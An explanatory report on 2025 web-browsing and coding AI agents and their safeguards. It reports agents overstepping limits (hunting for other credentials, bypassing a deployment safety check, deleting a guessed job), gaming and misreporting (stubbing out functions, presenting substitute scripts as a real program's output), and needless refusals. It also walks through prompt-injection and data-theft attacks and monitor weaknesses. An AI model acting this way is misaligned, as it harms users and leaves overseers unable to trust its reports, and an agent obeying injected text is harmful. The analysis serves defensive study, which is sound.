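# Web-browsing and code-writing AI agents released in 2025: safety and oversight

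## What the 2025 agents are and what they do without supervision

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is finished. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and other companies released two kinds of agent to the public. A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms on them. A coding agent reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands. Both kinds change things outside the conversation, such as a shopping order or a company's database. An agent's error can therefore do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's error does damage only if a person acts on it.

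In *Introducing Operator*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a looser definition from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who described agents as systems that "can do work for you independently". How independently they work depends a good deal on the program around the model.

### The agent loop

The model only produces text, and a second program, called the harness, carries out the actions. Michael Bolin, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes its cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model then either writes a message for the user or requests a tool call, which is one action such as a click, a file edit or a shell command (a text instruction to the computer). The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output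 to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle ends when the model writes a message without requesting another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The tests are short programs that check whether the code in that file behaves as it should. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The model next calls tools to read auth.ts and the test file. It then edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth pass, the model calls no tool and reports the fix. Nothing in the loop itself requires a person between the user's one-line request and the model's one-line report.

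A browser agent goes through the same cycle with screenshots in place of command output. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes one version, in which the harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model reasons about it and the earlier ones before choosing to click, scroll or type. The harness performs the action with a virtual mouse and keyboard and takes a new screenshot. Some agents can also read a page as text. One of OpenAI's trial tasks was to create a project called "Weekend Grocery Shopping" in Todoist, an online to-do list, and add seven products to it. The model had to find and click the button for a new project, type the name in the form that opened, and then add the products one by one, with a new screenshot after each action. It succeeded in all ten attempts.

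OpenAI's agent did worse when the request was vaguer or the website was harder to use. It found a townhouse in Seattle within a budget in three of ten attempts. It also succeeded in three of ten searches for a London concert hall, but in eight of ten when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed to the site's filters. OpenAI chose these tasks to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, and ten attempts is a small sample. On OSWorld, a standard set of tasks that cover a whole desktop computer, the same model completed 38.1% in January 2025, compared with 72.4% for people. A failed attempt can still do harm, because the agent clicks and types until it fails.

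A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run approaches the limit, the harness replaces the older part of the prompt with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. For example, it could drop a user's instruction to leave one folder alone. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness sends with every request.

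Developers can add several kinds of check between the model's request for an action and the harness's execution of it. A permission prompt requires the user's approval before the action runs. Users who have to approve many actions stop paying attention to them, which developers call approval fatigue. A classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, can decide instead of the user. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it allows, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, ten of them dangerous, a classifier with a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1% would allow two of the dangerous calls and block about ten of the harmless ones.

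A sandbox limits which files and parts of the network the agent can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) enforces these limits without judging individual actions.

None of these checks necessarily ends the run. When a user or a rule blocks a tool call in Claude Code, the model receives the refusal as the result of that call. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot continue. Because it may well try another approach, the next check has to be adequate for that approach too.

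### The releases of 2025

An agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has, depends largely on where it runs and whose logins it uses. The table describes each product roughly as it was when first released.

| Release | Where it runs | Whose logins it uses | What it may do unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: Operator (OpenAI) | A Chrome browser on OpenAI's servers | The user's, once the user signs in there | Browse and fill in forms; it should ask before it places an order or sends an email |
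| February: Claude Code (Anthropic) | The user's terminal | Whatever the user's command line can reach | Read files and run a few safe commands; it asks before edits and most other commands |
| March: computer-use model in OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models | A browser or virtual machine that the outside developer sets up | Accounts that the developer provides | Whatever the developer's code agrees to execute |
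| April: Codex CLI (OpenAI) | The user's terminal | Those on the user's machine | Read files; by default it asks before edits and commands |
| May: Codex in the cloud (OpenAI) | An isolated container on OpenAI's servers | A connected GitHub account, where the code is stored | Edit code and run tests; the user reviews the result |
| May: Jules (Google) | A virtual machine in Google's cloud | A connected GitHub account | Carry out a plan that it has shown the user, then offer the changes for review |
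| June: Gemini CLI (Google) | The user's terminal | Those on the user's machine | Read files; by default it asks before edits and commands |
| July: Comet (Perplexity) | A browser on the user's computer | The user's open sessions | Read pages, click and fill in forms during a task |
| July: ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | A remote browser and terminal | The user's, plus connected services such as Google Drive | Browse, run code and make spreadsheets; it should ask before purchases and emails |
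| August: Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | An extension in the user's Chrome | The user's open sessions | Act on sites the user has allowed; it asks before purchases and publishing |
| October: ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | A browser on the user's Mac | The user's open sessions, unless the user chooses logged-out mode | Open tabs and click; on sites such as banks it pauses unless the user is watching |

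Operator and Claude Code are at opposite ends of the range of access that these agents have. Operator worked in a browser that OpenAI hosted, and Willison describes how OpenAI's staff took control of that browser during the demonstration to type in a credit card number. He advised users to start a fresh session for every task so that the agent would not carry over logins from the last one. A user who followed that advice exposed only the accounts that the task needed. Claude Code has no such separation by default. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes its reach as "Any command you could run", which on a programmer's machine can include commands that change a live service with paying customers.

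The same guide explains that Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit, but that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems such as databases, which the user cannot undo the same way.

Atlas falls between these two. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other applications on the computer. But it could act as the user in web accounts where the user might already be signed in, such as email, an employer's documents and a bank. Restricting access to the computer does little for someone whose money and sensitive data are mostly in web accounts. Logged-out mode addressed that problem but made the agent less useful.

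The browser agents generally work alone until they reach a step with an outside effect, then ask the user. In 2025 Claude Code asked much earlier. It read files freely but asked before making changes and before running most commands, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes. For the model in its API, OpenAI could only give advice, because outside developers write the code that executes the clicks. OpenAI's guide *Computer use* recommends that developers run the agent in an isolated browser, restrict it to a list of permitted sites, and have it ask the user immediately before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a payment. The customers of these developers' products therefore depend on whether the developers took the advice.

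Several of these products had changed considerably by late 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company built Operator's browsing into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI has also replaced the preview version of its computer-use tool. It scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension instead. Codex is now the name of a family of coding agents for the terminal, the cloud and the code editor. Claude Code can now work in the browser through Anthropic's Chrome extension. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, on most paid plans, a classifier would decide on tool calls by default instead of the user.

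The replacements generally do more between human decisions. Atlas barred its agent from downloading files, while OpenAI advertises downloads and help with account logins as features of Atlas's successor. The preview tool in the API returned one action at a time, each followed by a new screenshot. According to OpenAI, the current tool returns a batch of actions, and the developer's code runs the whole batch before the model receives another screenshot. Safety therefore depends more on the models and classifiers and less on a person watching. These changes don't by themselves make the newer products less safe, since better models and classifiers could more than make up for them.

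### How long the agents work alone

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which are too short to measure the best models. A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need, not to how long the agent ran. Because the model fails half the time on tasks of that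 length, a careful person would not leave it to do one unsupervised.

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted to switch because Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Claude Code translated all 535,496 lines and that the result passed Bun's full set of tests within 11 days, with one engineer supervising. He ran about 50 workflows, each of which started many agents and passed work between them. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The work cost around $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges outside customers, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

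Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The two reviewers worked in separate conversations and did not see the first agent's reasoning, because Sumner thinks that the author of a change, human or model, is biased towards getting it accepted. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first complete translation took about two days. None of the translated code worked yet, and most of the remaining time went on fixing some 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

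Sumner supervised the workflows by reading what they produced and having Claude change their instructions when he found a fault. About two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing one copy of the project began to interfere with each other by using version-control commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work, so he had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, agents took this to mean that they could replace troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the practice stopped within hours. Some of Bun's own tests use up a machine's memory or connections. Instructions weren't enough to contain those tests, so he had the operating system enforce limits, but the machine still crashed several times.

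This is a vendor's account of its own product. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The conditions were also unusually good, because the agents had a working program to copy and over a million automatic checks to detect errors in the copy. Even so, Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), and he says the team has fixed them all. As an outside check, Willison (2026) searched the installed Claude Code program, found the names of 563 Rust source files, and concluded that the port is running on millions of devices. This confirms that Anthropic shipped the port, but it doesn't show how much supervision the work took.

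The port is closer to METR's figures than "a year of work in 11 days" suggests. Sumner split the work into thousands of small jobs, such as one file or one part's compiler errors, and many of those may well fit within a time horizon of hours. By then, nobody was approving each action. At its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, faster than anyone can read, and the person in charge supervised the process and sampled the output.

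### Causes of harm

Lists published by OpenAI and Anthropic together give four causes of harm by agents: a user who intends harm, an honest mistake by the model, an overeager action and an outside attacker. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists harmful user requests, harmful model mistakes and hostile websites. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides the model's mistakes into honest mistakes and overeager actions. It leaves out the malicious user, presumably because the classifier it describes exists to hold the agent to what the user wants.

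A malicious user can use the agent to harm someone else, for example by defrauding them. Permission prompts don't prevent this, because the malicious user is the one answering them. The developer has to train the model to refuse, or detect the misuse and close the user's account.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it gets a fact wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. When OpenAI tested the model behind Operator without its safeguards, the model set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

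An overeager action is a harmful step that an agent takes beyond what the user authorised while trying to complete the user's task. The agent may overstep even when it has its facts right. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that hit a login error halfway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Another agent tried to deploy new software, failed a safety check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. These steps are hard to catch because each looks like sensible problem-solving, and a colleague with the right permission might have done the same.

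An outside attacker works mainly through prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that an agent treats as instructions even though its user did not write it. The agent loop makes this possible because the harness adds each web page and file to the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has to work out which parts to treat as instructions. Willison worries about prompt injection more than about accidental damage. This is reasonable because an attacker, unlike an accident, can look for the most valuable target and keep trying until something works.

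Real incidents can have more than one cause. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the job belonged to a colleague, the agent was wrong about whose it was, but it was also overeager in trying to delete a job based on a guess. Better information might have prevented the mistake, but only a firmer limit on what the agent may do without asking would have stopped it from acting on the guess.

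A possible fifth cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic writes that it does not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. OpenAI tested whether Operator could acquire money and computing power if it tried. Operator rented a powerful processor online in 60% of attempts and failed the other two main tasks every time. Such tests measure a model's ability but not its inclination, which is what people dispute. The record of an agent's actions often cannot settle that dispute, because an agent that gathers credentials to finish the user's task may leave exactly the same trail as one that gathers them for its own purpose.

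## OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent, and the checks built into them

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States. Its system card, published the same day, describes checks against harmful requests, model mistakes and hostile websites. OpenAI trained some of these checks into the model, such as asking before it sends an email, and built others into the surrounding software, such as a list of blocked websites. The trained checks sometimes fail, while the software applies a rule every time, even if the rule is poor.

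### Refusing harmful tasks

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods, and Operator refused 97% of the tasks in an internal test set, whose size OpenAI does not give. In these tests, the harmful request came either at the start of the conversation or partway through it. In one published example, a user asked Operator to order regulated chemicals to a home address, and it declined. Each test seems to have contained an openly harmful request, so the result is weak evidence of how Operator would respond to a fraud that consists of ordinary-looking steps, such as creating a profile and writing to strangers.

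A determined user would also try jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its refusals. OpenAI used StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, and scored each model against the 10% of techniques that worked best on each prompt. Operator scored 0.66 out of 1, and GPT-4o, the chat model it was built on, scored 0.37. The test covers conversation rather than clicking, but it is probably a better guide than the 97% figure to what a persistent user could achieve.

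Operator's caution led it to refuse some harmless requests. It passed OpenAI's standard test for needless refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

Software outside the model also limited malicious users. OpenAI blocked many gambling sites, adult sites and shops that sell drugs or guns, regardless of the model's output. Automated checkers reviewed conversations as they happened and could warn or block the user. Other systems and human reviewers looked for deception and similar abuse afterwards. The system card has no figures on how much misuse these checks catch.

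### Catching the model's mistakes

OpenAI tested how often the model made mistakes on its own by giving it 100 prompts of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, with the safeguards switched off. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and two cases in which the model wrongly removed labels from many emails at once. With a sample of 100, the true rate of errors this serious could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. OpenAI also chose the prompts before it knew what real users would ask.

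OpenAI relied mainly on asking users for confirmation to stop these errors from doing damage. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes the rule from Operator's system prompt, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had extracted. Operator should ask before the final step of any task with effects outside the conversation, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. Asking less often helps reduce approval fatigue.

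OpenAI tested how reliably Operator asked users for confirmation on 607 tasks that covered 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have (its recall). The system card does not report how often it asked unnecessarily.

OpenAI also states that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. It does not explain how it got this number, and it reports no second error count for the 100 prompts. The number is close to the recall, as it would be if OpenAI had assumed that users catch every mistake they see. Real users will miss some, because an email to the wrong Anna looks much like an email to the right one, and a hurried user may approve it.

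OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some tasks rather than depend on the user's attention. These were bank transactions, share trading and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job application. Operator refused 94% of such tasks in OpenAI's synthetic test set.

Operator also hands control of the browser to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, Operator takes no screenshots of what the user types while in control. The model therefore never receives the password, so no web page can trick the model into revealing it. The account is still exposed, however, because the agent can act in it once the user has logged in.

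Watch mode covers part of that gap. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator pauses when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. The software enforces the pause, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising a risky step. However, watch mode can only establish that the user is present, not that they are following what the agent does. The card includes no test of watch mode or of the handover.

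### Prompt injection and the monitor

OpenAI measured the model's resistance to prompt injection on 31 scenarios that had each worked on an earlier version of the model. Without any mitigation, the attacks succeeded in 62% of the scenarios. Adding warnings to the model's instructions lowered this to 47%. The rate was 23%, or about seven of the 31, for the final model, which OpenAI had also trained to resist such attacks. OpenAI's staff reviewed these remaining failures by hand and judged only one to be truly concerning.

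Because OpenAI picked attacks that had already worked, 23% is probably higher than the rate for an attack chosen at random. But the set contains no attacks invented by someone who had seen the final product. OpenAI hired outside testers in twenty countries to look for new weaknesses but told them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm. They sometimes used mock websites and emails instead, and OpenAI acknowledges that their findings may not capture the worst real cases.

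A second model monitors the screen while Operator works and pauses the run if it detects a suspected prompt injection. OpenAI tested it on 77 injection attempts from its testing sessions, and it caught all but one, a borderline case that had not misled Operator. It also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. If those false alarms were spread evenly, a task with 50 screens would stop unnecessarily about 15% of the time. Willison (2025) reproduces an example from the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which Operator stopped at the words "I can assist with any user request" and waited for him to mark the screen as safe.

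After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% within a day. Such a quick repair is valuable, but it also suggests that 79% is the better estimate of recall on attacks OpenAI has not yet seen, which are the most useful to an attacker.

### The o3 version of Operator

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reports modest gains on the original tests. The new version refused every harmful task in the three categories tested in January. Its needless refusals on agent tasks fell from 30% to 13%. It asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%, and did so before every financial transaction in the test set.

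Susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%. With 31 scenarios, that is a difference of about one scenario, which is weak evidence that the new model was safer. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged and described it as the primary defence.

OpenAI's addendum appears to make an error in comparing how well the old and new Operator resist jailbreaks. It gives the old version a StrongREJECT score of 0.37 and the new one 0.97. But 0.37 was GPT-4o's score in January, when Operator scored 0.66, and the 0.97 comes from a different and probably easier measure. The two scores therefore don't show a large improvement.

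### ChatGPT agent's wider access

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, gave attackers more tools to exploit than Operator did. Besides Operator's remote browser, it had a terminal, connectors to the user's outside accounts, and deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing long reports from many web sources. An attacker could now use a web page to try to make the agent fetch a private file and send it elsewhere within one task.

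In response, OpenAI limited the terminal to GET requests, which fetch data from a website, and allowed these only for downloading images, certain datasets such as official government statistics, and associated information. Limiting what the terminal may fetch is necessary because even a web address can carry private data. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts from a user's earlier conversations, so that an attacker could not extract them. Once the agent entered a sensitive site, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI said it might revisit each of these restrictions.

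For the new system card, OpenAI ran several tests on all three models. The table gives the share of cases in which each model did the right thing.

| Test | Operator (January) | o3 Operator (May) | ChatGPT agent (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores stray instructions in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resists theft of data that it would first have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
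| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent was better than o3 Operator at ignoring stray instructions but worse in both tests of data theft. Data theft is the more serious weakness in a product with connectors, which give the agent access to users' data in other services. In the tests where the agent would first have to fetch the data, a third of the attacks succeeded against the model. All these results are for the model alone, and the product's monitors, confirmations and network limits would have stopped some of the attacks. The system card doesn't give results for the complete product or the number of attacks in each test.

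Confirmation recall barely changed across the three models. OpenAI's new scores for the two Operator versions are one to two points below those it first published, and it doesn't explain the change. OpenAI considers ChatGPT agent's score of 91.0% an underestimate because the grading wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. The agent did much better where failing to ask would matter most, requesting confirmation before every financial transaction, every change of access permissions, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

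OpenAI also checked by hand whether the agent would accidentally reveal sensitive data, for example by typing it into a form. The agent passed all eight tests, but eight is too few to establish much, since an agent that fails 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about 6% of the time.

OpenAI has since replaced all the models these scores describe, and its developer guide now focuses on GPT-6 models. Its later training against prompt injection belongs to the history of ChatGPT Atlas. The 2025 figures remain useful as a record of how much risk OpenAI accepted at launch and which checks it relied on to contain that risk.

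### The "High" designation in biology

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause such harm. OpenAI rated Operator "Low" in January, when it completed only 1% of a set of laboratory and design tasks, partly because it misread long DNA sequences in screenshots. ChatGPT agent could process text in a terminal instead of reading it from screenshots. OpenAI treated the agent as "High", a first for one of its launches, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold.

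OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models were already close to the threshold. Each new model might add only a little capability, so a developer that waits for one clearly dangerous step could cross the threshold without noticing. The argument is sound, but it applies nearly as well to o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier with a lower rating.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the agent that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. The agent did about as well as o3 on tasks that did not require searching many sources. But on ten very hard questions that depended on finding obscure publications, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Part of this gap arose because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. Still, the pattern fits the agent's main difference from o3, which is the ability OpenAI added to search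 and combine sources.

SecureBio also observed a failure that matters well beyond biology. The agent could not install a protein-design program, so it wrote its own substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real program. A user who read only the final report would not have known about the substitution.

Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the unrestricted agent. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience by compressing days of research into minutes. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. To test novices, OpenAI then hired people with scientific training outside biology to answer long questions about two dangerous biological agents. Groups with ChatGPT agent scored 50.5% on one quiz and 36.9% on the other, compared with 44.7% and 37.8% for groups with only search engines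 and other ordinary resources. Each group had between 33 and 48 people, and OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The groups with ChatGPT agent also used a version with safeguards, so their scores do not show what the model could do without them.

The designation required OpenAI to add safeguards before launch. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give no detailed, usable help on biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. A fast classifier checks every conversation for biology and passes anything it finds to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. Both check the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the final output. OpenAI also bans users who seek such material, may report extreme cases to the police, and pays selected researchers to find jailbreaks.

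OpenAI tested each layer on difficult material. The model alone gave a safe response to 87.9% of prompts that biosafety experts wrote to defeat it. The fast classifier found 96% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in its own test set. If the layers failed independently, about 2% of the experts' prompts would get through all of them. The true share could be higher, because a disguise that gets past one model may also get past the next, and an attacker can try many times. Bans therefore matter, and in a trial of the process OpenAI's staff found and banned the accounts of all the testers who were active over two days. OpenAI has measures against people who return under new accounts, but it reports no test of those measures.

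Independent testers attacked the complete system before launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had access to the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy text, which ordinary attackers would not have. It found seven universal attacks, which work for many different harmful requests, and OpenAI patched all seven. OpenAI said it would send the institute the updated system for more testing, but the system card doesn't include results from that testing. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three ways to get past some layers of protection, but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant than other models it had tested similarly. It also warned that the protections relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

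Transformer's article *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* (2025) credited OpenAI with taking precautions and the UK institute with making the product safer, but objected that the public was relying on companies' goodwill. It pointed out that xAI had released Grok 4 the week before without any safety information.

### The same model through an API

OpenAI began selling Operator's model to outside developers in March 2025, in a preview for selected customers. These developers got the model with OpenAI's training but without the checks built into the Operator product. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) lists some substitutes, including warnings about prompt injection and confirmation prompts for sensitive tasks. It also recommends human oversight when the model is used on whole desktop computers, where it was less reliable. When OpenAI moved Operator to o3 in May, API customers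 stayed on the older model.

The table compares the two arrangements.

| Check | In Operator and ChatGPT agent | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful tasks | OpenAI trains the model to refuse | OpenAI trains the model to refuse |
| Restricting websites | OpenAI blocks prohibited sites | The developer has to set the limits |
| Detecting suspicious text on screen | OpenAI's monitor pauses the run | OpenAI can attach a warning, and the developer's code handles it |
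| Approval before a risky step | The model asks and OpenAI's interface shows the question | The developer has to show the question and return the answer |
| Typing in passwords | The user takes over the browser | The developer has to build the handover |
| Pausing when nobody is watching | Watch mode | The developer has to build it |
| Isolating the browser | OpenAI hosts it | The developer isolates it, or pays for a hosted one |

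According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company has run classifiers on API traffic since GPT-5 to detect hazardous information and stop users from obtaining it. Developers can also send OpenAI an identifier for each of their users, which presumably helps it trace abuse to one person instead of a whole company.

The warnings about risky actions depend much more on the developer. When the API attaches a warning to an action, the developer's code has to send back an acknowledgement before the run can continue. OpenAI intends for a person to make this decision, but a program can also send the acknowledgement. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from a company that hosts browsers for agents, includes starter code that acknowledges every warning automatically. Steel tells developers to replace this with human approval before they release a product, but a developer in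 a hurry may skip that step.

Developers have reported opposite problems with these checks on OpenAI's developer forum. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer whose agent worked directly in Windows asked how to stop the error or have the agent ignore it. In *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, the model tried to confirm an action with the user, as it had been trained to do, but the API attached no warning that the developer could acknowledge, and the run got stuck.

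OpenAI has since given developers more detailed advice. An earlier version of its guide, which mentions GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, reserves a few actions for the user, such as the last step of changing a password. The agent should always ask immediately before certain other actions, such as installing software or changing sharing settings. Permission in the original request is enough for others, including uploading files and logging in to a site the user named. The guide counts typing private data into a form as sending it, since a website can record the text before anyone submits the form. It also lets the agent solve a CAPTCHA after asking, whereas Operator had to hand control to the user.

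The current guide includes sample code that sets much firmer limits than a trained habit does. In one example, the agent must find the locker number for a parcel, and the code permits only screenshots and left clicks on a single control. The code rechecks the control's position just before the click, in case the page has changed since the approval. At the end, the program reads the page to verify that the details are open, instead of relying on the model's report. Even an agent that followed an injected instruction could do very little within those limits. But few real tasks are so narrow, and the developer has to work out equally precise rules for each one.

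For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model operate the browser by writing short programs. Each program may contain many actions and choose between them as it runs. OpenAI's sample code for connecting such an agent prints each program and waits for a person to type "yes" before running it. Operator's users had to decide things like whether to send a particular email, but here the person has to read code and work out what it will do, which many customers of the finished product won't be able to do.

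## ChatGPT Atlas and hidden instructions in web pages

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser for Macs with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. Customers on the Plus, Pro and Business plans could turn on agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types for the user. Unlike Operator, this agent worked in the user's own browser and could use any account the user was logged in to there.

According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent could not use saved passwords, ChatGPT's memories or autofill data, such as stored addresses. A week after launch, OpenAI also gave the agent its own clipboard, which presumably stopped it from pasting something the user had copied earlier, such as a password. As with Operator, however, an attacker could still try to use the agent to act in an account the user was logged in to, without learning the password.

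### Why prompt injection works

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the unread messages in an inbox, and a stranger has put an instruction in one of them. The model processes the request and the messages as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token until it has produced a summary or a tool call. The stranger's instruction influences these predictions, so the model may produce the tool call that the stranger wanted. The harness cannot determine from the call alone whose instruction led to it.

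Developers can label the messages as untrusted and train the model to ignore any instructions inside the labels. Attacks then fail more often, but the labels are tokens in the same stream as the rest of the text, and nothing guarantees that the model will ignore the instructions inside them. The user may also be unable to notice the attack, because a page can contain text that the browser doesn't display but some agents read.

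David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem that programmers know how to fix. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a name, and a carelessly written website runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

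He is also wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He recommends that developers assume some attacks will succeed and limit what the system can do when one does. He likes a rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that had just read a stranger's email could then do no more in the user's accounts than the stranger could. This would defeat most attacks, but it would rule out much of what people want from a browser agent, such as reading an invitation and adding the event to a calendar.

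### The same-origin policy

Browsers protect users from malicious pages with a rule called the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. A page's origin consists of its scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. When a script, a small program inside a page, tries to read another page's data, the browser blocks it if any part of the two pages' origins differs. A malicious site open in one tab therefore cannot read a bank balance shown in another. The policy also separates a page from anything embedded in it, such as another company's advertisement.

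The policy restricts scripts but lets users move data between sites. A user who copies an account number from a bank's page into a form elsewhere has chosen to do so. An agent can move data in the same way, but the text of a page can influence what it does.

For example, a user might ask the agent a question about a bank statement, and the answer stays in the agent's conversation. The user then opens a discussion forum and asks the agent to reply to a post, where an attacker has planted an instruction to include details from the statement in the reply. If the agent obeys, it types the details into the reply and publishes them. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read another site's data. If the agent is logged in to both sites, an instruction planted on one could also make it act on the other, such as by submitting a form.

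Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, point out that when an agent controls the browser, the policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. The browser used to stop one site from reading another site's data every time, but the user now depends on a model that usually ignores the attacker's instructions.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

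OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two months after the launch, describes an attack that the company found in its own testing. An email containing hidden instructions sits in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats its text as an instruction, and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

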